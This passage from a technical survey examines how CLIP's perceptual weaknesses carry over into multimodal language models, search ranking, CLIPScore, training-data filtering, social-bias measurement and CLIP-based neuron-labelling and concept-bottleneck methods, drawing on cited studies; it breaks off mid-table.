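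Training the encoder along with the language model can also lose information. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-OneVision, whose developers fine-tuned its SigLIP encoder. On six tests, such as outlining objects and following them through a video, the fine-tuned encoder with its connector did worse than the original SigLIP. The language model then added some information back. Its best image vectors did better than the connector's output on every test, but better than the original SigLIP on only three. Liu and colleagues picked those vectors from all the layers and attention heads, so the comparison shows what information is available to the model but not whether the model uses it. For a third of the questions about artistic style in one benchmark, the model contained the information needed for the right answer but answered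 incorrectly.

#### Can the language model make up for a weak encoder?

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) deliberately weakened CLIP. They used photos of animals and people with labelled parts, such as a cat's ear, and checked how highly the language model's vectors for the patches showing the ear ranked the word "ear". This task depends on context, because a small patch of fur is hard to identify without the rest of the cat. The researchers stopped the patches of each part from drawing on the rest of the image in CLIP, in the language model or in both.

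Blocking the exchange of information between image patches in the language model alone hardly affected performance, which suggests that the language model mostly uses what CLIP has already worked out. Blocking it in both CLIP and the language model made the model much worse at identifying the parts. With the exchange blocked only in CLIP, the language model recovered most of the lost performance, so it can rebuild context from other patches when the encoder hasn't done so.

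The other patch tokens still contained information about the rest of the cat, so the language model could compensate by combining information that CLIP had left separate. It couldn't restore a detail missing from every patch token.

### How do newer models do?

Current models do much better on MMVP than GPT-4V did, but published scores are hard to compare. The results site Wizwand lists a best accuracy of 86.3%, which almost certainly counts single questions, because it matches 259 of the 300 questions but no whole number of the 150 pairs. Depending on how the 41 errors fall, the pair score could be anywhere from 72.7% to 86.0%, about twice GPT-4V's 38.7% or more. The 86.3% is still below the 95.7% that people score on single questions.

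*AMVICC* (2026) tested eleven models on MMVP. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored 55.6% on questions about viewpoint. Llama 3.2 90B Vision, an older open model, did best overall, and its only clear weakness when scored on pairs was counting.

CV-Bench, a later benchmark, tests counting, spatial relations and depth. In February 2026, Wizwand's *Multimodal Perception on CV-Bench* listed scores of 89.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 89.2% for Kimi K2.5 and 84.2% for GPT-5.1. Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the best models can probably do better now. Qwen3-VL scored 86.7% with 235 billion parameters and 85.0% with 4 billion, so a much larger language model added little on this test.

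The companies behind the leading closed models generally don't publish which image encoders their models use, so these scores can't show how much the models inherit from their encoders. More is known about open models, such as Gemma 3, which uses a SigLIP encoder. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) compares a new encoder with SigLIP 2 and the encoder from Qwen3, pairing each with the same language model.

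The MMVP questions remain hard even without a pre-trained image encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (November 2026) trains image encoders from scratch for a language model with 4 billion parameters. Two of these systems scored 63.0% on MMVP. This must again be the share of individual questions answered correctly, for which guessing gives 50%. The systems are small and weak on other tests too, but their errors can't come from CLIP's weights.

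Some errors may persist because a model relies on what it has learned about similar pictures. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic optical illusions so that the right answer changed, and found that many models kept their original answer. If a model's training data often describes the two lines in a famous illusion as equally long, the model may repeat this even when one is clearly longer. But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, and the paper also lists low image resolution and poor visual features as possible reasons.

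### Which errors come from the encoder?

One way to test for inherited failures is to change only the encoder, as Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla did. They compared encoders trained on the same ImageNet photos, keeping the language model, training data and number of image tokens the same. The weighted average score for locating described objects was 17.8% with a small Vision Transformer and 39.2% with VMamba, a similarly sized encoder that scans the image in several directions. The scores for answering questions about images were much closer, at 57.3% and 62.1%. The choice of encoder can therefore greatly affect how well a model locates objects, even if it has less effect on question answering.

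A bad result with one encoder doesn't prove that its features lack the information the task needs. After training on object detection, a medium-sized VMamba scored 47.9% on locating objects, while a smaller and a larger version scored only about 15%. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla stabilised some combinations by changing the image format or the connector, so part of the problem was how the components fitted together. Yang and colleagues found that newer encoders of similar size also bring only modest gains on general benchmarks.

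The evidence is clearest for left and right in simple photos, where CLIP scores poorly because of how it compares images with captions. A language model that receives the patch tokens need not repeat the error. LLaVA's trouble with dog breeds comes mainly from the language model or its training, since CLIP recognises most of the same dogs. Many of LLaVA's errors about colour and material probably have the same source, although the share depends on the probe used.

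The cause of the failures on MMVP's finer details is still uncertain. Neither the correlations nor the gains from DINOv2 show that CLIP's patch tokens lack the answers. A probe that receives the patch tokens and the question could test this for each pair. If the probe couldn't distinguish the rabbit facing left from the one facing right, but succeeded with another encoder, that would be good evidence that the error starts in CLIP.

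## Do classifiers, search engines and automatic scores inherit the failures?

Zero-shot classifiers, image search engines and CLIP scores are the systems built on CLIP that are most exposed to its failures. They directly use the cosine similarity of two pooled vectors, so a difference that barely changes the similarity has little effect on the result. Unlike image generators and multimodal language models, they have no trained network after the encoder that could learn to respond to small differences between vectors.

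These systems also have to act on tiny differences in similarity. A search engine ranks one photo above another even if their similarities to the query differ only in the fourth decimal place. If the encoder ignores what the user asked about, the order depends on something else, such as the photo's background or style.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested how much CLIP relies on the background when it classifies animals. They downloaded photos from the wildlife photo-sharing site iNaturalist, removed the unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. A small CLIP model trained on LAION data classified the photos, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. If its accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, they put the photos with the background it classified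 most accurately in an easy group and those with the background it classified least accurately in a hard group.

The resulting test, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photos of 45 kinds of animal. The small model recognised 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of the vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees.

The last column of the table comes from a second version of the test, for which ResNet-50 replaced CLIP in choosing the photos:

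| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop | Drop in second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small LAION CLIP, used to choose the photos | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| DFN, large, 384 pixels | 90.2% | 83.7% | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 12.7 |

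Wang and colleagues conclude from the first version that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. The second version largely reverses that result, so the comparison mostly shows that each kind of model does worst on photos chosen for the mistakes that kind of model makes. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 was not used to choose the photos for either version, and it lost 14 to 15 points on both.

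The likely cause is the training data. If most photos of polar bears show snow, the snow helps match a photo to its caption, and the contrastive loss rewards the encoder for using it. The team searched LAION's images for 44 of the animals and counted backgrounds among the 100 closest matches. Polar bears appeared on snow in 17 images and on grass in one. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals.

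#### How much of the drop comes from the background?

The hard photos could also be harder for other reasons. A vulture in a tree, for example, has a different pose from one in flight. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) checked this by cutting out the animals, enlarging them and placing them on plain grey. The gap between easy and hard photos fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, so more than half of it remained without the original backgrounds. The 6.5-point reduction may also come partly from the enlargement.

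*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) attributes even less to the background. Its method groups similar patches of an image, blocks CLIP's class token from using each group in turn, and measures how far the similarity to the predicted class falls. It counts an error as background-driven if the groups that cause the largest drops lie outside the animal.

A mid-sized CLIP model got 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong. The method attributed 6.2% of the errors on easy photos and 7.3% of those on hard photos to the background. Errors attributed to the background therefore affected 2.0% of the easy photos and 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Most of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. However, the method probably understates the background's effect.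 Water in a photo could change which of two similar birds the model picks even if the bird itself contributes most of the similarity, and the method would then attribute the error to the bird.

Tests that change only the background behind an animal give clearer evidence. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds shown on water backgrounds and 70.1% of those shown on land.

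Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes against 20 backgrounds, from beaches to kitchens. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell by 23.8 points on average, though some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. Poor editing is unlikely to explain the drop, since people rated the edits 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, according to the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026). But a kitchen may contain other objects from ImageNet's list, which would also lower accuracy.

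Backgrounds do mislead CLIP, although CounterAnimal's drops overstate how much. Newer encoders are also misled. On images with edited backgrounds, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 56.5% and the best SigLIP 2 model scored 64.9%. A large DFN model scored highest of the 18 encoders, at 65.2%. Shrinking the object as well reduced the DFN model's accuracy to 39.3% and raised the share of its errors that the method attributed to the background from 16% to 30%.

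Training a classifier on labelled examples doesn't necessarily help. *From What to How* (2025) examined over 220 failure cases and found that CLIP resisted misleading correlations better than linear classifiers did. CLIP did worse when a class name was ambiguous or when the image contained writing, which can lead it to classify the writing instead of the object.

### Natural variation across three tasks

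In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist tiny malicious changes to pixels. They used images with misleading words, unaltered photos that ResNet-50 models had misclassified, and generated pictures of ten kinds of animal. For the generated pictures, a program repeatedly altered prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day" and kept the prompts whose pictures a classifier most often misclassified.

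CLIP classified 38.25% of these generated pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the program had searched for failures, this figure doesn't estimate CLIP's ordinary accuracy. The versions fine-tuned against pixel changes did worse than ordinary CLIP on the photos that had fooled ResNet-50, at 34.2%, and on real objects with misleading labels, at 31.6%. Fine-tuning an encoder to resist one kind of change can therefore make it more vulnerable to another.

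The other two tasks were segmentation, where a system marks the pixels that belong to an object, and answering questions about images. Accuracy again fell on the difficult images, and SigLIP 2 was the most robust overall. The question-answering comparison is weak evidence about the encoders, because Jia and colleagues paired CLIP with an older question-answering network and SigLIP 2 with Gemma 2, a modern language model. Gemma 2 could account for much of SigLIP 2's lead on that task.

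### What happens to a search query

Suppose someone searches for "a dog to the left of a sofa" in a collection with 50 photos that match and 50 with the dog to the right of the sofa. The search engine will probably put these 100 photos near the top because they show both objects. But their order will hardly depend on which side the dog is on, as Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's tests showed, so about five of the first ten results would show the dog on the wrong side.

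"A street without cars" can be worse than a coin toss, because the word "cars" pulls the query's vector towards photos with cars. Here is a toy model with one entry for streets and one for cars, again with invented numbers:

| Query | Query vector | Similarity to empty street (1, 0) | Similarity to busy street (1, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a street" | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| "a street without cars" | (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 1.00 |

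The engine ranks the empty street first for the shorter query, but adding "without cars" reverses the order. A user would get better results by typing "an empty street".

Winoground's image score measures the same ability on real photos. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of 11.5% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, less than half of what guessing gives. On the stricter group score, the model got 8.5% of the basic examples with spatial relations right and none of those with negation. The negation result may rest on very few examples, because every score in that category is a multiple of 20%.

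A multimodal language model that Lin and colleagues trained scored 57.5% on the same image test. A search engine could use CLIP to find a few hundred candidates, then use such a model to reorder them. That would help with the dog and the sofa, where the right photos are already among the candidates, but not if photos of busy streets had kept all the empty ones off the list. The model also has to process every candidate again for each new query, which makes searches slower and more expensive.

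### Social bias in search results

Backgrounds affect results because the vectors contain an association that the user didn't ask for. Associations between social groups and pleasant or unpleasant words can affect a search in the same way. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, measured how closely such associations in the vectors match search results. They tested OpenAI's CLIP in two sizes and Salesforce's BLIP-2, which combines an image encoder with a language model.

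Their measure compares the vector *w* of one face with a set *A* of 25 very positive words and a set *B* of 25 very negative ones, each in a neutral sentence such as "This is the word happy":

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

If a face's average similarity is 0.20 to the positive words and 0.21 to the negative ones, and the standard deviation of the similarities is 0.01, *d* is −1. On a standardised scale, the associations were most negative for Black women (−1.43) and Black men (−1.31). They were mildly positive for White men (0.44) and White women (0.45), and most positive for Asian women (1.21).

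The researchers then used each face as a query, retrieved the 500 closest of about 20,000 words and averaged how positive people had rated those words. They did this for 1,000 images from each of six groups, which included blends of real faces. Within each group, they calculated the rank correlation between *d* and the average rating, where 1 would mean that both measures put the images in the same order. In other experiments, they used text to search for images or measured which groups appeared in the results. Across 114 analyses, the average correlation was 0.83.

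That average includes 42 baseline analyses, which checked, for example, whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The four experiments that tested social bias had averages of 0.78 to 0.91, so leaving out the baselines changes little.

High correlations are unsurprising, because both measures use the same similarities. *d* compares a face with 50 of the words, and the search ranks all the words by their similarity to that face. Ghate and colleagues reply that the correlation isn't trivial, since it varied between groups and was as low as 0.51 for Asian men in one test with BLIP-2.

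The correlation shows that, within a group, faces with more negative associations retrieve more negative words. It could be just as high for a group that isn't treated unfavourably overall, so it also doesn't measure how biased the results are. The differences in *d* between groups are better evidence of bias, and the correlations make it likely that those differences reach the search results. The evidence that larger models pass on more bias is weaker, because it relies mainly on two sizes of CLIP.

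### CLIPScore

*CLIPScore* (2021) introduced a way to rate an image caption without comparing it to captions that people have written. Developers of image generators later adopted it to check whether a picture matches its prompt. For a caption vector *c* and an image vector *v*, the formula, as given in *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025), is

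$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

Multiplying the similarity by 2.5 rescales the scores without changing their order. Suppose the prompt is "three dogs on a beach" and the similarity is 0.300 for a picture with three dogs and 0.299 for one with four. The scores are then 0.750 and 0.7475. If the picture with four dogs also had a more typical beach, it could easily score higher.

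Averaging scores over thousands of pictures reduces such accidental differences, so it can reveal a small but consistent tendency to score the correct picture higher. It can't help if the encoder has no such tendency, as with left and right in many tests. With negation, the generator that more often draws what the prompt excludes could even get a higher average.

### VQAScore

Instead of comparing vectors, VQAScore, by Lin and colleagues, gives a multimodal language model the picture and asks, "Does this figure show 'three dogs on a beach'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes". The model can combine the words of the prompt with separate parts of the image, which isn't possible when comparing two pooled vectors.

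The version that did best, CLIP-FlanT5, still uses a CLIP image encoder. Its language model, FlanT5, lets the image's vectors draw on the question, unlike LLaVA-1.5's. The table shows how well each score agreed with people's judgements:

| Test | CLIPScore | VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5 | VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrawBench | 49.1 | 82.2 | 85.3 |
| EditBench | 60.6 | 70.6 | 77.0 |
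| COCO-T2I | 63.7 | 79.4 | 85.0 |
| TIFA160 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 71.2 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 76.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 |

For the first three tests, the number is the percent chance that a picture people judged to match its prompt scores higher than one they judged not to match. CLIPScore did no better than chance on DrawBench. The last two rows show how often the score ranked two pictures the same way people did. The Pick-a-Pic test has only 100 examples, so the eight-point lead there is weak evidence.

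The results suggest that much of CLIPScore's trouble comes from comparing pooled vectors, since a system that also uses a CLIP image encoder can do far better. Fine-tuning CLIP on human ratings was less effective. PickScore, one such model, scored 72.3 on DrawBench, but its group score on Winoground was 6.8%, below the 7.8% of OpenAI's ViT-L/14. VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 reached 46.0%, compared with 85.5% for people, so it still makes many mistakes when the arrangement matters.

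To score videos, Lin and colleagues average VQAScore over separate frames. The average agreed with people's ordering of videos 66.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for CLIPScore. But a score computed from separate frames can't reliably detect motion errors, such as VideoFusion's spinning turbine.

VQAScore dates from 2024, and researchers can now use stronger multimodal language models as judges. Those judges can still share errors with the generators they evaluate, especially if developers trained the generator to score well with the same judge.

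### Filtering training data

Captions from the web often have little to do with their images. To remove the worst matches, a developer can compute CLIP's similarity between each image and its caption, then keep only the pairs above a cutoff or a fixed share with the highest similarities. A photo of a polar bear captioned "IMG_2041" will usually score low and be removed.

The filter can also favor some correct pairs over others. If CLIP associates polar bears with snow, a photo of one on grass may score lower than a photo of one on snow, even though both captions are right. Suppose a collection has 90 photos of polar bears on snow and 10 on grass, and the filter keeps 80% of the snow photos and 50% of the grass photos. That leaves 72 on snow and 5 on grass, so the share on grass falls from 10% to 6.5%. A new encoder trained on the filtered collection could then rely on snow even more.

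The CounterAnimal results seem to contradict this prediction. Among ViT-L/14 models, accuracy fell from easy to hard photos by 16.0 points with LAION's data, but by only 9.4 with DataComp and 10.2 with DFN, which are both heavily filtered. Wang and colleagues conclude that better data reduces the reliance on backgrounds. But the collections also differ in ways other than how strictly they were filtered, and not every filter uses CLIP similarity scores.

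Results on Agarwal and colleagues' edited images also cast doubt on that conclusion. On CounterAnimal's hard photos, the DFN model beat the LAION model by 14 points, 80.6% to 66.3%. On the edited backgrounds, models of the same size trained on these collections scored 59.1% and 59.7%. The DFN model may simply be better at recognising animals in iNaturalist photos, since it also led by 8.5 points on the easy ones.

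Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Their comparison is better evidence that filtering can pass on a weakness, in this case CLIP's sensitivity to written words.

A 2024 audit by Hong and colleagues, cited by Ghate and colleagues, found that CLIP-based filters excluded data related to marginalised groups at higher rates than data about well-represented Western groups. Ghate and colleagues also cite a comparison of 131 CLIP models in which the choice of training data and filter predicted social bias better than architecture, model size or the amount of data. So switching to a larger encoder trained on the same filtered data is unlikely to remove the bias.

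## Is it sound to explain one poorly understood model with another?

Researchers also use CLIP to explain other vision models. They use its comparisons of images with words to name what a part of a network responds to, to build classifiers whose decisions people can read, or to describe the kind of picture a classifier gets wrong. CLIP's blind spots can make such an explanation false even if the network being explained works well. CLIP can still be useful for generating hypotheses about other models, but its output is weak evidence until someone tests it with a method that doesn't rely on CLIP.

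### Naming neurons

Much of this research concerns neurons, the individual units of a network. For each image, a neuron outputs a number called its activation. If a neuron has high activations for dogs and low ones for everything else, "dog" is a good label for it. An earlier method, Network Dissection, finds labels by comparing activations with images in which people have marked the objects. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the marked images with CLIP's similarity scores.

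Their program needs a set of images and a list of candidate labels, such as 20,000 common English words. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP embeds every image and every label, and the program stores all the similarities in a table with one row per image and one column per label.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program records the neuron's activation for each.
3. The program picks the label whose column best matches the activations.

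For the last step, the program turns each image's similarities into probabilities $p(t\mid x)$, as in zero-shot classification. In the simpler of the paper's two main versions, it takes the set *B* of images that activate the neuron most and gives each label *t* the score

$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_{x\in B}\log p(t\mid x)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

Here *p*(*t*) measures how well the label fits the top images of an average neuron in the same layer, and λ sets how much that counts against the label. Suppose *B* contains two images, λ is 1 and there are only three labels. The probabilities are invented:

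| Label | Probability for each image | Product for both images | Product for an average neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| dog | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 2.08 |
| grass | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.69 |

"Animal" fits the two images best, but it also fits the images of many other neurons, so the program chooses "dog". The standard version uses only the top 100 images and weights them by rank.

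Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where the right label for each neuron is the name of its class. Choosing among the 1,000 class names, the program was right for 95% of the neurons. When the formula was plain cosine similarity between the activations and the columns, it was right for only 15.9%. Hidden neurons have no official label, so the researchers judged the results for 500 random ones themselves and found a good match for 65.5%.

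The program can even name things its images don't show. Using a collection without dogs, it found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons, because a label only has to fit the neuron's top images better than the other labels do. For the same reason, it always ranks some label first, even when none is right.

### Building classifiers and describing errors

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores named concepts, such as "yellow beak", and then works out the class from those scores alone. A user can read which concepts led to an answer and correct any that are wrong. The original models needed people to label the concepts in every training image. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated this work:

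1. GPT-3 lists the features, surroundings and broader categories of each class, and a filter removes items that are too long, too similar to each other or too close to the class name.
2. CLIP scores every training image for every remaining concept.
3. A new layer on top of a frozen network learns to produce outputs that follow CLIP's scores, with one output per concept.
4. A linear classifier learns the classes from these outputs, using only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

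With 4,505 concepts, the resulting model got 72.0% on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original network. To keep the concepts truthful, the method drops any output that doesn't follow CLIP's scores closely enough, but this only checks agreement with CLIP. If CLIP gives high "yellow beak" scores to every photo of a blackbird, including those taken from behind, an output that does the same will pass.

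*Domino* (2022) looks for groups of similar inputs on which a classifier often fails. It embeds the inputs with an encoder like CLIP, groups them by both their vectors and the classifier's errors, and describes each group in words. A developer might learn that a cup detector fails on "cups in a dark kitchen". Domino needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on models whose weights are private. However, CLIP places photos of cups to the left of a plate among photos of cups to the right, so if the detector fails on the left-hand ones, Domino is unlikely to separate them.

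### Language models that explain neurons

*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. GPT-4 was given passages of text along with a neuron's activations, and it wrote a label for the neuron. A language model then predicted the activations from the label alone, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values.

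*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested these labels more directly. It checked whether each neuron activated on text that fit its label and stayed inactive on other text, and whether changing the neuron had the effect the label implied. Even the highest-scoring labels had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or none of the implied effect.

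Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers score labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that activates only for pets. Six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and these are the scores of four possible labels:

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap of the two groups |
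|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In many studies, people look at the images that most activate a neuron and judge whether its label fits. Their judgments measure only the first column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet".

The team tested 18 such measures by altering correct labels, either deleting half of their matches at random to make them too narrow or adding false matches to make them too broad. Only five measures reliably gave the altered labels lower scores. Correlation was one of them, but it failed when researchers computed it from a mix of top and random examples, as Bills and colleagues did.

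A later study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), tested labels for 100 random neurons in each of two ImageNet networks. It scored them by correlation, a measure that passes tests of its soundness. Crowd workers marked which images fit each label, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how well the label correlated with the neuron's activations over the whole image collection. The average correlation was 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.19 for the best method, Linear Explanations. Two newer methods based on language models averaged only 0.12, perhaps because they describe the images that activate a neuron most too specifically.

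These averages combine results based on human judgments alone with results that also use SigLIP's output for each image. With human judgments alone, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.150 on one network and 0.123 on the other. A correlation of 0.15 means the label accounts for about 2% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since workers were wrong about 13% of the time in a trial, but most of these neurons clearly do much more than their labels suggest.

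A shared encoder can also affect an evaluation. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to help choose its labels, and adding SigLIP to the judging raised its score on the second network from 0.151 to 0.238, the largest gain of the five methods. It had the highest score even without SigLIP in the judging, but adding SigLIP widened its lead.

### Why an explanation can be wrong

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin objected to explaining one model with another. If an explanation always agreed with the original model, nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a user can't tell whether the current case is one of them. Rudin recommends models that people can understand directly, at least for high-stakes decisions.

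This is a strong argument against using an explanation to justify an individual decision. It is weaker against using a label to choose the next experiment, where a wrong label only wastes some time. If CLIP defines the concepts in a concept bottleneck, nobody understands how the concept scores are produced, even though the bottleneck seems to meet Rudin's demand by making readable concepts part of the classifier.

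#### Differences that CLIP can't name

CLIP-Dissect can't tell two labels apart if CLIP gives them the same similarity to every image, because both labels then get the same score whatever the neuron does. For example, a neuron might respond only to dogs facing left. If CLIP scores "a dog facing left" and "a dog facing right" almost equally for every photo, the choice between them depends on incidental effects of wording. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that their method works well only for concepts and images that CLIP handles well.

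CLIP's trouble with parts of objects is a serious weakness, because concept bottlenecks often rely on them. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared images where a part was visible with images of the same class where it wasn't. On bird photos, the average CLIP score for the part was 15.6 in both cases, and 12.7 for a different class without the part. Across three collections of birds, monuments and everyday objects, the images of the same class without the visible part scored higher in 40% to 50% of comparisons.

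CLIP's score for a part therefore depends more on the kind of object than on whether the part is in the picture. This can make an explanation circular. It might attribute a "bird" classification to the beak when the high "beak" score came from CLIP recognising the bird.

#### Consistent errors

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how such errors affect a finished model. They used drawings of a single object, such as a red striped square, so they knew the true label for every concept. They trained label-free concept bottlenecks with labels from CLIP and from DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2. They also trained a similar model with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text. For comparison, they made a random 25% of the true labels wrong.

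| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, trained classifier | Classes correct, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The last column replaces the trained classifier with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, such as "red, striped and square". The trained classifier can hide a false concept because it uses the scores regardless of their names. If the output named "red" responded to stripes, the classifier would learn to treat it as a sign of stripes. The team found that even concepts with random directions gave competitive accuracy on a standard photo benchmark.

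Random errors do little harm because they have nothing in common for the concept layer to learn. But if a labeller says "boat" whenever it sees water, the layer learns to detect water. For the simple models in the paper's analysis, the pull away from the true concepts is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\otimes f(x)\big]$$

where $\tilde c$ is the supplied label, $c^*$ the true one and *f*(*x*) the network's activations. This average is zero if the errors are unrelated to the activations, even if there are many of them.

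The drawings are unlike the photographs these labellers learned from, so the labellers may be more accurate on ordinary images. Grounding DINO's 85% is less impressive than it looks because it rarely detected these concepts, and a labeller that nearly always outputs "absent" is often right when most concepts are absent. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking labellers by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranks first on this measure even though its concepts did worst with the true rule, so a low correlation is not enough to show that the concepts are sound.

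#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can correctly detect a concept in an image by responding to something else in the image. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows a model correctly detecting a lamp's shade while responding most strongly to its stem, and detecting a cat's leg mainly from the background. Counting how often the model names the right concepts wouldn't reveal either error.

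### Testing labels by experiment

The main defence of these methods is that the explainer only has to propose a label, which can then be tested by an experiment on the network. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to ordinary science. Its method takes the labels CLIP proposes, generates images of each with Stable Diffusion, and counts how many of those images activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do.

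CLIP produced two labels for one neuron from the same top images: "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Pictures for the first label activated the neuron 98% of the time, but pictures for the second did so only 26% of the time. Both labels sound plausible, so without the experiment a reader would have no reason to doubt the second.

On an ImageNet network, pictures made from CLIP-Dissect's labels activated the labeled neuron 55% to 58% of the time, depending on the list of candidate labels. Pictures made from the new method's labels did so 86% of the time, but the method discards labels that do badly on this same test, which by itself raises the average. Without that step, it scored 73%, which is the fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect.

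*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment in a loop. A language model proposes a label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the language model then uses the network's activations to try to find a better label. In one case, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, about a quarter of the final labels were missing from the fixed lists that other methods use.

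For an ImageNet network, a picture made from LINE's label activated the neuron more than a control image did 97% of the time, compared with 87% for CLIP-Dissect. But this measure, AUC, failed the tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* because it can reward labels that are too narrow. The correlation between the neuron's activations and SigLIP's scores for the label was only 0.081 for LINE, compared with 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect. LINE is better than CLIP-Dissect at finding something that activates a neuron, but its labels still explain little of the neuron's overall behaviour.

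The generator is another weak point, because Stable Diffusion gets its text vectors from CLIP. Suppose a neuron responds to lamps and the proposed label is "a desk without a lamp". If the generator draws the lamp anyway, the neuron activates and the false label passes the test. Real photos avoid this problem. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) used new images from Google to test labels from a method that doesn't use CLIP. It counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the matching images activated the neuron, and confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons. This threshold can still be too lenient. The neuron labelled "snowy mountain" activated for 95% of matching images, but also for 53% of the others.

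Another defence is that the explainer needs to be reliable only on the task at hand. Even if CLIP can't tell which way a dog is facing, it may be good enough to recognise that a neuron responds to dogs. The 95% accuracy on class names supports using CLIP for whole objects, but it is little evidence of reliability on parts, numbers or spatial relations, which ImageNet's classes hardly test.

### How shared errors hide blind spots

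Suppose a developer uses one model, the auditor, to search for distinctions that another model, the target, misses. Each misses 20% of all distinctions. The auditor can report a blind spot only if it detects the difference itself, so the developer needs to know how often the two miss the same ones. If both miss a share *p*, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, they both miss

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

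of all distinctions. Dividing by *p* gives the share of the target's blind spots that the auditor overlooks:

$$p+\rho(1-p)$$

For 100 distinctions, 20 of which the target misses, the results are:

| Correlation of errors | Blind spots found | Blind spots overlooked | Share overlooked |
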